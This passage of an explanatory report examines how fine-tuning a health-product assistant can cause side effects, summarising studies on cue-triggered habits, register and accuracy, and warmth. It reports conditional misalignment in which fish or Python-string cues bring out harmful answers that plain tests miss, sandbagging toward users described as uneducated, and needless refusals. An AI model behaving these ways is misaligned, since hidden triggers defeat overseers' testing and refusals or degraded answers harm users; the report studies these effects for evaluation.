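| HumanEval, programming (%) | 45, 49 | +4 | +4, −13, +3 |

Reinforcement learning did less widespread damage than SFT, with no loss on mathematics or misconceptions and almost none on medical reasoning. But its loss on TriviaQA was about as large as SFT's. With 500 questions, the 6-point drop is probably more than chance, although the test's strict matching may have exaggerated it. MASK has 125 items and HumanEval 164, so chance could explain the changes on both. The share of non-sycophantic answers on a separate test dropped from 3.6% to 3.1%, but it had little room to fall.

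The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a safer way to add warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used it on only one model, in a single run, and that model wasn't among the three they used for SFT. The training data also differed, and much of the SFT damage had already appeared to come from the ShareGPT conversations, based on their no-tone control. The experiment has no equivalent control for the reward. A second run on the same prompts that rewarded general quality but not empathy would show whether the drop in trivia accuracy came from the empathy reward or from the rest of the training.

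## Whether the look of a question switches the model's behaviour

OpenAI rewarded a model for using creature metaphors under one system prompt, and the metaphors spread to answers written without that prompt. A habit can also stay limited to prompts like those it was trained with, so that only customers who write in a similar way see it. Which of these happens depends partly on what the training data leave unspecified.

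### A mixture with two missing combinations

Suppose Halden's developer has heard that training on product data alone makes a model terse, and mixes in general health conversations to prevent this. Staff wrote the product questions in formal sentences, with short bulleted answers. The health questions come from a public collection of chats and are casually worded, with answers in full paragraphs.

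| | Formal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Product question | "Does Halden Night Syrup contain paracetamol?" (short bullets) | No examples |
| Ordinary health question | No examples | "got this itchy rash on my arm, what is it" (full explanation) |

The model could learn to answer product questions briefly, or it could learn to answer formally worded questions briefly. Both rules reproduce every training answer, so they have the same loss. They differ only on the two kinds of question missing from the training data, which are informal questions about products and formal questions about anything else. If the model learned the rule based on wording, a parent who writes "Could you please tell me what might cause a rash in a two-year-old?" would get three bullets.

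A toy model shows how much the data leave open. Let t be +1 for a product question and −1 for an ordinary one, and let w be +1 for formal wording and −1 for casual wording. Suppose the probability of a short answer is

P(short) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·t + b·w))

where training adjusts a and b. In the training data t and w always have the same sign, so only the sum a + b affects the loss. If training brings the sum to 4, the model gives short answers to 98% of formal product questions and 2% of casual health questions, however the 4 divides between a and b. For the parent's formal health question, the exponent depends on b − a instead. The chance of a short answer is 2% if topic carries all the weight, 50% if the two share it equally, and 98% if wording carries it all.

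A real language model has billions of weights and may rely on whichever feature its earlier training made easier to use. The gap in the data still allows either feature to be used. Adding formal health questions with full answers to the data would close the gap, because any model that relied on wording would then have a higher loss.

### A model that rejects correct sums

Commercial chat models learn from many datasets at once, so gaps like this are probably common. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers assemble their data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Every chunk has accidental patterns in its wording or layout, and a model can learn to use these as signals for when to apply the behaviour.

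One example comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply contains the right sum, so the model can still do the addition. Something about the question seems to make the model disagree before the arithmetic can affect its answer.

Murray and colleagues then asked about 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. These are some of the results:

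| Question | "No" answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100 |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100 |
| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90 |
| Is two+5=7? | 65 |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0 |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0 |
| 2+5=7? | 0 |

Switching between "Is it correct that" and "Is it true that" changed the model's answer every time, though a human reader would treat them as the same question here. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern of grammar or formatting that separated the failures from the successes. The answer also depended on the numbers, as Haiku rejected most small sums but tended to accept those in which the two numbers were equal or one was double the other. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same kind of error less consistently. Murray and colleagues could not trace the cause of this behaviour because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

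### What the failure rates mean

To look for more cases, Murray and colleagues built an automated search that repeatedly generates prompts and builds new ones from the features of those that caused the worst failures. They ran it on models from late 2025 and on Tülu 3, an open model, for five behaviours that are useful in some situations and wrong in others. For each combination they checked the search's top 75 results:

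| Model | Refusing a harmless request (%) | Wrongly contradicting the user (%) | Analysis that ignores the user's needs (%) | Needless code (%) | Needless mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
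| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages show how much of its list the search could fill with failures, not how often the models fail in normal use. Sonnet's 100% for refusals means that the search could fill the list with 75 needless refusals. At the paper's typical settings (15 parallel searches, 360 prompts per round and 5 to 15 rounds), the search tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. The 75 refusals are therefore roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the prompts, even though the search steered towards failures. The percentages also can't rank the models by everyday reliability, because a low figure may only mean that the search missed the model's weak points, a possibility that Murray and colleagues mention for the low mathematics scores.

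The individual failures are still informative. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different kinds of weather into Python code, apparently because the list repeated the word "if". Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and replied that the "stubborn boy" was a donkey. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function whose name contained "voucher" and warned of financial misuse.

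Most of the failures also persisted after rewording. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, made 20 variants of each with the same substance, and sampled 100 answers to every variant. Apart from the mathematics searches, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below those for the original prompts. But the variants were small changes of phrasing, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a formal prompt became a casual one.

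*Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that a search can find irrelevant instructions that change a model's answers and accuracy, with effects that depend on the combination of model and test. Some can make a model keep choosing the first option. Finding such a prompt doesn't prove that a particular dataset caused the behaviour. To show that, researchers need to see the training data, and preferably change it and train again.

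The search found far fewer failures with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and those it did find were harder to reproduce. Halden's assistant will have its own system prompt, so testing without it could overstate how often such failures occur.

### Tracing the switches to training data

The causes are easier to study in Tülu 3 because its developer, the research institute Ai2, released the roughly 940,000 examples it was trained on. Murray and colleagues matched the model's failures to training answers that showed the same behaviour, then looked for features that the corresponding prompts shared.

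Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions about language. Its training data had many formal programming questions and few formal questions about anything else, so the model learned to associate formal vocabulary with requests for code. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those cases come from a single coding dataset.

A small number of training examples can change how a model answers questions that resemble them. Only 220 prompts, about 0.02% of the data, were used to teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but the model sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. It also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13 after training on several examples of refusing to give technical details of that phone.

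Other links between formatting and behaviour affected accuracy. One mathematics dataset made up 6.8% of the training mix. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appeared in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its answers used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run that tool, so it sometimes invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test questions without changing the problems, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The effect persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematical answers.

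A second test is closer to Halden's problem. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting information from a text, which use headings such as "Context:" and have one-word answers. Murray and colleagues formatted 1,500 logic questions the same way but didn't ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers were 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, hardly changed.

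The layout seems to have triggered a short answer, which removed the reasoning the model needed. Shi and colleagues measured the same damage after training on terse domain facts, but here it appears only when the question looks a certain way. The comparison with Qwen2 is suggestive, but the two models differ in many ways besides the extraction exercises. A version of Tülu 3 trained without those exercises would be a better control.

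### Changing the data and training again

Murray and colleagues did retrain models for another failure, Tülu 3's habit of rejecting true facts about inventions. About 250 of its training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correctly reject the claim. After this training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The training data had taught it to reject false claims in this form but included too few examples of accepting true ones.

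The researchers varied how many false claims with rejections and how many true claims with ordinary answers were in the training data. Using fewer false claims or adding true ones reduced mistaken rejections of true claims, and the models still rejected false claims over 90% of the time. This is good causal evidence that the look of a question switches the model's behaviour. It also shows that adding the missing type of example can weaken the switch without stopping the model from rejecting false claims.

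The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to challenge users. Leaving out the rest of the set also lowered the rate of wrong rejections. Training data about one question form therefore interact with a broader tendency to disagree, and a developer who checks each dataset separately could miss the combined effect.

The evidence is even clearer for a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ended its solution with "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics problem came in two numbered parts. The phrase appears in 93% of the more than 100,000 matching training answers. Models trained with the phrase deleted never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When the data contained some answers with the phrase and some without, the model used it at an intermediate rate. A question's format can therefore trigger a habit in only some answers, so five trial questions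 may not reveal it.

Murray and colleagues checked three of these links in the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and found all three at every size, most consistently in the smallest model. Later stages of training strengthened some links and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict.

One of those stages was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested how well preference data predict what DPO will change. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in actual changes to general features of the answers (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Developers can therefore use the data to predict some prompt-dependent changes, but less reliably than an overall change of style.

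### Sentence patterns and facts

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, another open family, on 21,606 statements that connect two names, such as Paris and France. To link wording to content, they gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They deliberately kept the words vague. A statement about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", while one about a genre followed a different pattern.

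The models then had to complete such sentences, in the wording from training or in other forms. The results for the instruction-tuned versions were:

| Model | Wording from training (%) | Same meaning in a new structure (%) | Pattern from another kind of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 93 | 53 | 42 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92 | 75 | 51 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94 | 84 | 40 |

Moving a fact into another pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points across models, including the versions without instruction tuning. Larger models handled a new structure better, but not a pattern that belonged to a different kind of fact.

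The design makes the 51 points hard to interpret. Because every sentence was vague, the pattern was the main clue to which fact was being tested. In one example, a model had to complete a sentence about Catalonia that followed the pattern used for saying what kind of thing something is. It wrote "province", which was sensible given its training, but the answer key required "Spain". The experiment shows that models readily use sentence form to choose between facts when nothing else distinguishes them. It doesn't show that form would override a clear question such as "Which country is Catalonia in?"

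Shaib and colleagues argue that form can override meaning, because the models still gave the trained answer about 90% of the time when key words were replaced with their opposites. But in one of their examples, "have a fundamental association" becomes "lack a superficial detachment". Lacking a detachment amounts to having an association, so the trained answer may still be right. When the researchers filled the same pattern with random words, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the models evidently needed familiar vocabulary as well as the pattern.

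Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training data built from fixed templates. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with synonyms in the templates they classed as familiar and 48% in the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. They classed a template as familiar for a given item if the model had already answered that item correctly with it. A model that fails with one wording will probably fail with a close synonym too, so part of the gap comes from how they classed the templates. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they couldn't confirm that it had been trained on these data.

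### Accidental patterns in the answers

A dataset can also have accidental patterns in its answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, inserted such patterns into 10% or 90% of the training examples for three kinds of task. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using SFT, DPO and KTO, a related method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The table gives average accuracy over the three models, at 10% and then at 90%:

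| Task and pattern | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers contain certain common words | 55.1, 56.7 | 77.5, 78.1 | 80.2, 80.7 |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8, 64.3 | 78.7, 77.9 | 80.0, 75.1 |
| Documents: right answers contain certain common words | 46.6, 46.9 | 30.5, 30.7 | 31.1, 30.6 |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9, 42.3 | 31.1, 30.2 | 30.4, 31.7 |
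| Documents: the answer is always in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9, 32.0 | 30.5, 30.1 | 30.2, 29.0 |
| Documents: the right answer is always "no answer" | 46.5, 10.8 | 30.9, 28.4 | 30.7, 20.0 |
| Instructions: answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5, 32.9 | 40.1, 37.1 | 38.4, 39.9 |

On two further instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so those tasks reveal little.

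Unnecessary words or dates hardly affected accuracy, even when they appeared in 90% of the examples. A model can copy an unnecessary date and still answer the question. Accuracy fell most where the pattern determined the content of the answer. After SFT on data in which 90% of the answers were "no answer", the models got only 11% of document questions right. The 70-billion-parameter model did worst, at 7%, so being larger did not prevent the drop.

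Only the answer-position pattern involves a cue in the prompt. It lowered SFT's score by 12 points, compared with about 1 point or less for DPO and KTO. This gap may not mean that preference training is safer, because the SFT runs made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. If each step moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate, they could move 20 times as far in SFT as in DPO. Shuieh and colleagues also report no scores for the initial models or for training without the patterns, so it is unclear how much harm the 10% level had already done.

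### A clean result on ordinary questions

The most direct comparisons of a question with and without its cue come from research on harmful answers. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Mixing in harmless data seems to prevent this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harmless data had removed the problem or only made it harder to see.

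Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was safe. The researchers then asked the model eight general questions, each in a plain version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. The plain versions produced no harmful answers. Among the fish and sea versions, 4.3% of answers were harmful when the user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the question was about a seafood dinner party. These three questions are a selection, and the effect varied widely across all eight.

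The model had learned to do more than poison fish recipes, since mentioning a fishing trip was enough to bring out other kinds of harmful behaviour. GPT-4.1 also gave some harmful answers to questions without such a cue, even when fish dishes made up only 10% of its training recipes, and it gave more as that share rose.

In another experiment, the cue was the format requested for the answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data, then tested them on the same plain questions, which were unrelated to programming. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python string, a piece of text in quotation marks inside a program. With the same system prompt but only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate was still 22.3%.

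Their explanation resembles the toy model. Fine-tuning can lower the loss by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or only where certain cues appear. Harmless examples in the training mix discourage a change everywhere but do little to prevent one tied to code. They can therefore push the model towards changing its behaviour only where the cues appear, and a standard test then shows no problem.

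Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked better in this experiment than mixing the two. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations gave almost no harmful answers to plain questions. The Python cue still raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.41%. Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden triggers after inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

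The important result for Halden is that a model can pass a test on ordinary questions yet behave differently when a prompt resembles its training data. The experiments don't show whether factual accuracy changes in the same way, because a judge model scored the answers for harm. The fish-trained model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, but Dubiński and colleagues ran that test only without the sea theme and didn't check whether the theme led to more factual errors. Poisonous recipes are also far more extreme than clipped or overly cheerful answers, and a milder habit might depend less or more on cues in the prompt.

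### Register and accuracy in the same experiment

There is strong evidence that training data can tie a behaviour to a cue. Removing or balancing examples changed Tülu 3's responses, and questions in the Python format brought out behaviour that plain questions did not. How often this affects ordinary customers is unknown, because the commercial failure rates come from a search and the controlled experiments used data whose patterns were deliberately made strong.

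There is less evidence for the danger in the Halden example, where formal or casual wording decides how accurate an answer is. None of these studies deliberately paired registers with different kinds of answer and then measured accuracy in every combination. The retraining on inventions comes closest, because it changed how often a model accepted true facts in a given question form, but that form isn't a register. The link between "elucidate" and code involves register, but Murray and colleagues didn't measure its effect on accuracy or retrain a model without it.

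In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, always under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. They scored the models for harmful answers, but not on ordinary trivia with and without that prompt, which would have shown whether the errors appeared only when the prompt was present. Even that test would have involved an explicit request for errors, which is a much stronger signal than casual spelling.

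A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same facts. The first copy would learn from formal questions with short answers and casual questions with full answers, and the second from the same material with the registers swapped. Both copies would then answer the same new health questions in both registers. If the errors moved to the other register with the swap, the fine-tuning data would be the cause. If both copies made more errors on casual questions, the more likely cause would be a weakness in the initial model.

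## Whether casual, emotional or non-native phrasing gets less accurate answers

A model may answer casually worded questions less accurately even before Halden trains it, so the developer needs to measure that gap in the initial model and check whether fine-tuning widens it. The cause also matters, because a model that misinterprets the question needs a different fix from one that gives worse answers to people whose wording makes them seem less capable.

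### Three reasons for a worse answer

Suppose a customer writes, "had night syrup at 8 then 2 paracetamol at 10 and my husband had 2 as well, can i have more before bed". The assistant might answer this less well than a carefully written version for any of three reasons:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is harder to read | The model counts the husband's tablets as hers | Asked to restate the question, the model gets it wrong |
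| The wording calls up another style of answer | The model understands her but sends a breezy line and skips the sum | The restatement is right, and the gap disappears when the model has to write out its working for both versions |
| The model infers something about the customer | It assumes she won't follow the details and leaves out the daily limit | The question stays the same, but accuracy changes when a separate sentence describes the person asking |

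These can overlap, since a description of the customer might also call up a style of answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the style of a prompt may affect accuracy. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, most of them on web text of a single register. The model trained on recipes and instructions did well at physical reasoning but barely beat chance on tests of world knowledge. The register of the training text therefore affects what a model learns. They didn't test whether a casual prompt makes a finished model draw on the less reliable part of its training.

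### Questions as people speak them

The best evidence for misreading comes from *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite test questions as transcripts of speech. The casual version imitates a podcast, with fillers such as "um", false starts and long chains of clauses, while the formal version imitates a prepared talk. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the original questions and both rewrites.

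Across six tests, casual wording lowered accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average and formal wording by about 2.5. The difference was largest in programming (6.2 points versus 1.5). Both wordings lowered accuracy by about the same amount on one set of mathematics problems and on a hard multiple-choice test.

Fillers were only part of the cause. Adding them to the original written questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting them from the casual transcripts did not raise it. The transcripts still had their run-on structure, with fewer than one full stop per question on average.

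To see what went wrong, the researchers read 20 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in writing and incorrectly in casual speech. In one, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have been played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model correctly worked out how many plays were left:

(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

In the casual version it applied the limit to both discs together:

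1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

The arithmetic is right both times, but the second calculation solves a different problem. None of the 20 errors was an arithmetic mistake. Eleven came from attaching a fact to the wrong thing or leaving it out, and five from answering with the wrong final quantity. In three cases the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the model didn't cause the error.

Qwen3-8B's thinking mode removed most of the loss from typing errors but only cut the loss from casual speech from 6.4 points to 5.5. This suggests that the main problem isn't a casual style that skips the working, because more reasoning should then have helped more. The comparison covers one model and 164 questions, but it agrees with the hand-checked errors.

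The check that each rewrite still asked the same thing was weak, because the model that wrote the rewrites also judged them. The model accepted 89% of the casual versions, and the loss in accuracy was nearly as large when only those were counted. A bigger limitation for Halden is that the result applies less to short text messages than to rambling dictation. "Will antibiotics sort this cold out or nah" has one clause and no facts to attach to the wrong person, unlike a customer's long dictated account of what she has taken.

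Having software condense such messages first would be a poor solution for Halden. When Hu and colleagues had a model compress the transcripts into concise textbook questions, the loss grew to 15 points. Some of that loss came from compression changing the meaning of questions, but even among rewrites judged to ask the same question, compression was the most harmful.

### Typos and second-language English

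Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, found much larger losses, including in a recent commercial model. They used a set of rules to rewrite test questions as the English of beginners with eight different first languages, and added typing errors at three rates. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, with typos at the highest rate and second-language scores averaged over the eight languages:

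| Model | Standard English (%) | With typos (%) | Second-language English (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 |

Light typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by less than a point. Hu and colleagues likewise found that accuracy held steady until about 12% of the words contained an error. A few typos are therefore unlikely to affect accuracy much.

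The 15-point loss from second-language wording probably overstates the loss real customers experience. People with beginner's English seldom use it to ask university-level questions, and rules that simplify a technical question can remove details the answer depends on. ChatGPT-5.2 lost slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model. A stronger model should cope better with awkward grammar, so some of the rewritten questions may no longer have had a clear answer. Having human experts answer the rewritten questions would show how many had this problem.

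For ChatGPT-5.2, second-language wording lowered accuracy by 15.3 points and severe typos lowered it by 4.9. Together they lowered it by 19.7 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. The paper reports that the combined loss for this model was far smaller than the sum, but this is inconsistent with its own accuracy figures. The Llama baseline also looks doubtful, because the lightest typos lowered accuracy by over 10 points in standard English but only about 1 point in the second-language versions.

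### Politeness, rudeness and pleading

Adding a rude or polite opening without changing the question itself seems to have little effect on accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put seven openings, from flattery to threats, before 570 MMLU questions. The gap between the best and worst opening ranged from 0.8 points for ChatGPT-5-nano to 3.0 points, or about 17 questions, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The effect of the rude opening also varied by model, with ChatGPT-4o getting its highest score and Gemini 2.5 Flash its lowest.

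Answer length varied much more than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens after the polite opening and 1,222 after the neutral one. The wording of a prompt can therefore change the style of an answer a lot with little effect on accuracy, at least when a system prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, as it did here. But tone alone can't explain the length differences, because the rude opening also told the model not to "give any extra text" and the neutral one asked for a single letter.

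An earlier study, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), tested emotional appeals by adding phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. Accuracy across six models rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

### When the model is told who is asking

Researchers test whether a model adjusts to the user by putting different short biographies before the same question. In 2022, Perez and colleagues did this with users described as "very educated" or "very uneducated". They reported that models gave less truthful answers to the "very uneducated" users, a behaviour they called sandbagging. They used only one test, TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and gave no scores for the models without a biography.

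Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added that baseline, a second test on school science, and biographies of non-native speakers. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The drop was largest for users who were both. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's could have been due to chance.

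Some of the loss came from refusals, which counted against accuracy. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". That reads as a judgement about the user, since the model answered the same questions for other people.

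Vaugrante and colleagues also tried the education biographies on their reasoning questions and found no such effect. Accuracy fell by about 1 point with either biography and was 0.1 points higher for uneducated users than for educated ones. Their six models included Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement, but a difference in questions may. A question about a misconception has a popular wrong answer that the model might associate with uneducated users, while a logic puzzle usually doesn't. The effect may be limited to questions where a popular belief is false, such as the one about antibiotics and colds.

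Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. The biographies were also blunt, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs tended towards caricature. A customer who writes "nah" gives a much weaker hint about her education than one whose message begins with a biography. These experiments show that a model can adjust its answers to a described user, but not that it infers such traits from how a user writes and adjusts its answers to them.

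### Whether warm training widens the gap

Ibrahim and colleagues provide the main evidence on fine-tuning. They added a first-person statement to each question, leaving the question unchanged, and gave it to the initial and warm models. Some statements expressed an emotion, others a relationship with the model or how much was at stake. The researchers also tested versions in which the user stated a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the initial ones:

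| What the user added | Extra errors after warm training (pp) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference to the model | 5.24 |
| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last figure has its own baseline of 6.8 points, from a separate analysis, so it shouldn't be compared with 7.43.

To find out whether warm training made the models more sensitive to sadness, one subtracts the gap on plain questions from the gap on sad ones. This is called a difference of differences:

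11.9 − 7.43 = 4.47 pp

For example, suppose the initial model gets 20% of plain questions and 22% of sad ones wrong. With these gaps, the warm model would get 27.4% and 33.9% wrong. Sadness would raise the initial model's error rate by 2 points and the warm model's by about 6.5, which is 4.47 more. By the same calculation, warm training added 1.44 points to the increase in errors from emotion in general and 5.3 points to the increase from a false belief combined with an emotion.

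Arithmetic can explain part of such a widening. The regression that produced the 7.43 figure treats warm training as multiplying the odds of an error by about 1.53, which adds 7.7 points to an initial error rate of 20% and 10.5 points to one of 40%. Anything that makes questions harder for both models will therefore widen the gap in points, even if the training has the same proportional effect. But a multiplier of 1.53 can't add more than 10.6 points at any error rate, so it doesn't fully account for the 11.9-point gap with sadness. The 11-point gap with a false belief is barely over that limit, and false beliefs did raise errors in both kinds of model.

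The result for sadness is hard to explain as misreading caused by a distracting extra sentence. Statements of anger and happiness also added a sentence, but the gap with them did not differ significantly from the gap on plain questions. The warm models may have shifted into a comforting style or avoided contradicting a sad user. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The narrower gap with deference is less certain. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but there were eight individual contexts, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

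It is also unclear how much of the extra sensitivity to sadness comes from warmth. Repeating the same subtraction for the models trained on cold answers, or for a model trained on the original answers, would show whether other fine-tuning also makes a model more sensitive to a user's sadness.

The gap in accuracy between written and casual questions can shrink because the model gets worse at written ones, so Halden should look at both accuracy figures as well as the gap. Hu and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to handle casual speech as well as writing. One setting closed a 3.7-point gap, mainly because accuracy on written questions fell from 60.9% to 58.0%. Accuracy on casual speech rose by only 1.1 points.

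### The EmoFact results

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues built a test called EmoFact for the same problem. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one. They gave these to Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and to versions of both trained on warm answers. The table shows how emotion changed accuracy on five of the tests. The "extra loss" is the difference of differences, and is positive where emotion hurt the warm model more:

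| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, initial and warm (pp) | Extra loss (pp) | DeepSeek-R1, initial and warm (pp) | Extra loss (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −4, −5 | +1 | −4, −1 | −3 |
| TruthfulQA | 0, 0 | 0 | +2, −1 | +3 |
| MedQA | +4, −1 | +5 | −3, −3 | 0 |
| Medical-o1 | −14, −4 | −10 | −6, −5 | −1 |
| GSM8K | +11, −2 | +13 | −6, −2 | −4 |

Warm training increased the loss in four of the ten comparisons, reduced it in four and left it the same in two. The results for sadness alone are similar for DeepSeek-R1, with an extra loss only on TruthfulQA, of 6 points. Each test contributed 100 or 200 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

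This doesn't refute Ibrahim and colleagues' finding, because the two studies used different warm models. EmoFact's were trained on about 4,800 examples chosen to resemble the tests, including medical and mathematics questions, rather than on the ShareGPT conversations. Training on medical questions may have helped Llama keep to the question when the user is upset. EmoFact's models also had only about 8 billion parameters, and all but one of those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were larger. Still, EmoFact shows that warm training doesn't always make a model more sensitive to emotion.

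The position of the emotional sentence mattered more than the training. On Medical-o1, the initial Llama lost 1 point when the sentence came before the question and 26 when it came after. It sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Both orders give the model the same information about the user, so an inference about the user can't explain the difference. The model probably treats whatever comes last as the request.

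That might also explain why the initial Llama's honesty score on MASK rose by 24 points when the emotional sentence came last but fell by 1 when it came first. MASK tests whether a model will assert something it doesn't believe, for instance by asking for an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues suggest that emotion makes the model more careful, but a model would get the same credit for honesty if it responded to the user's distress and never wrote the article.

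### From register to accuracy

The claim that models give less accurate information to people who write casually or in a second language assumes that the model infers something about the user from their wording, then gives a worse answer because of that inference. The biography experiments test only the second step. In the wording experiments, much of the loss in accuracy may simply have occurred because the model misread the question or because rewriting the question damaged it.

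To test the whole claim, researchers could combine the two designs by asking each question in formal and casual wording, and stating in half the cases that the writer is a pharmacist. If that statement restored accuracy on the casual questions, the errors probably came from what the model had inferred about the writer. If it made no difference, misreading or style would be the more likely cause.

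The evidence that fine-tuning widens the accuracy gap concerns what users say about their feelings and beliefs. None of these experiments measured whether training for warmth or on product facts makes a model worse at handling casual or non-native wording in particular. For Halden, the message closest to the tested conditions is from the mother who can't stop coughing before her daughter's wedding and begs to hear that antibiotics will help. She is distressed, hopes for a false answer, and makes her plea at the end of the message.

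## Measuring the side effects

Suppose Halden's tuned model answers product questions well and sounds kind. To find out what else the training changed, the developer has to compare it with the initial model on ordinary health questions, worded the way customers word them:

1. Freeze the initial model. Save the exact version, the system prompt and the sampling settings, and use the same prompt and settings for every model in the test. If another company hosts the model, save its answers too, because the host may withdraw it.
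2. Train a no-tone control with the same settings, to separate the cost of warmth from the cost of further training.
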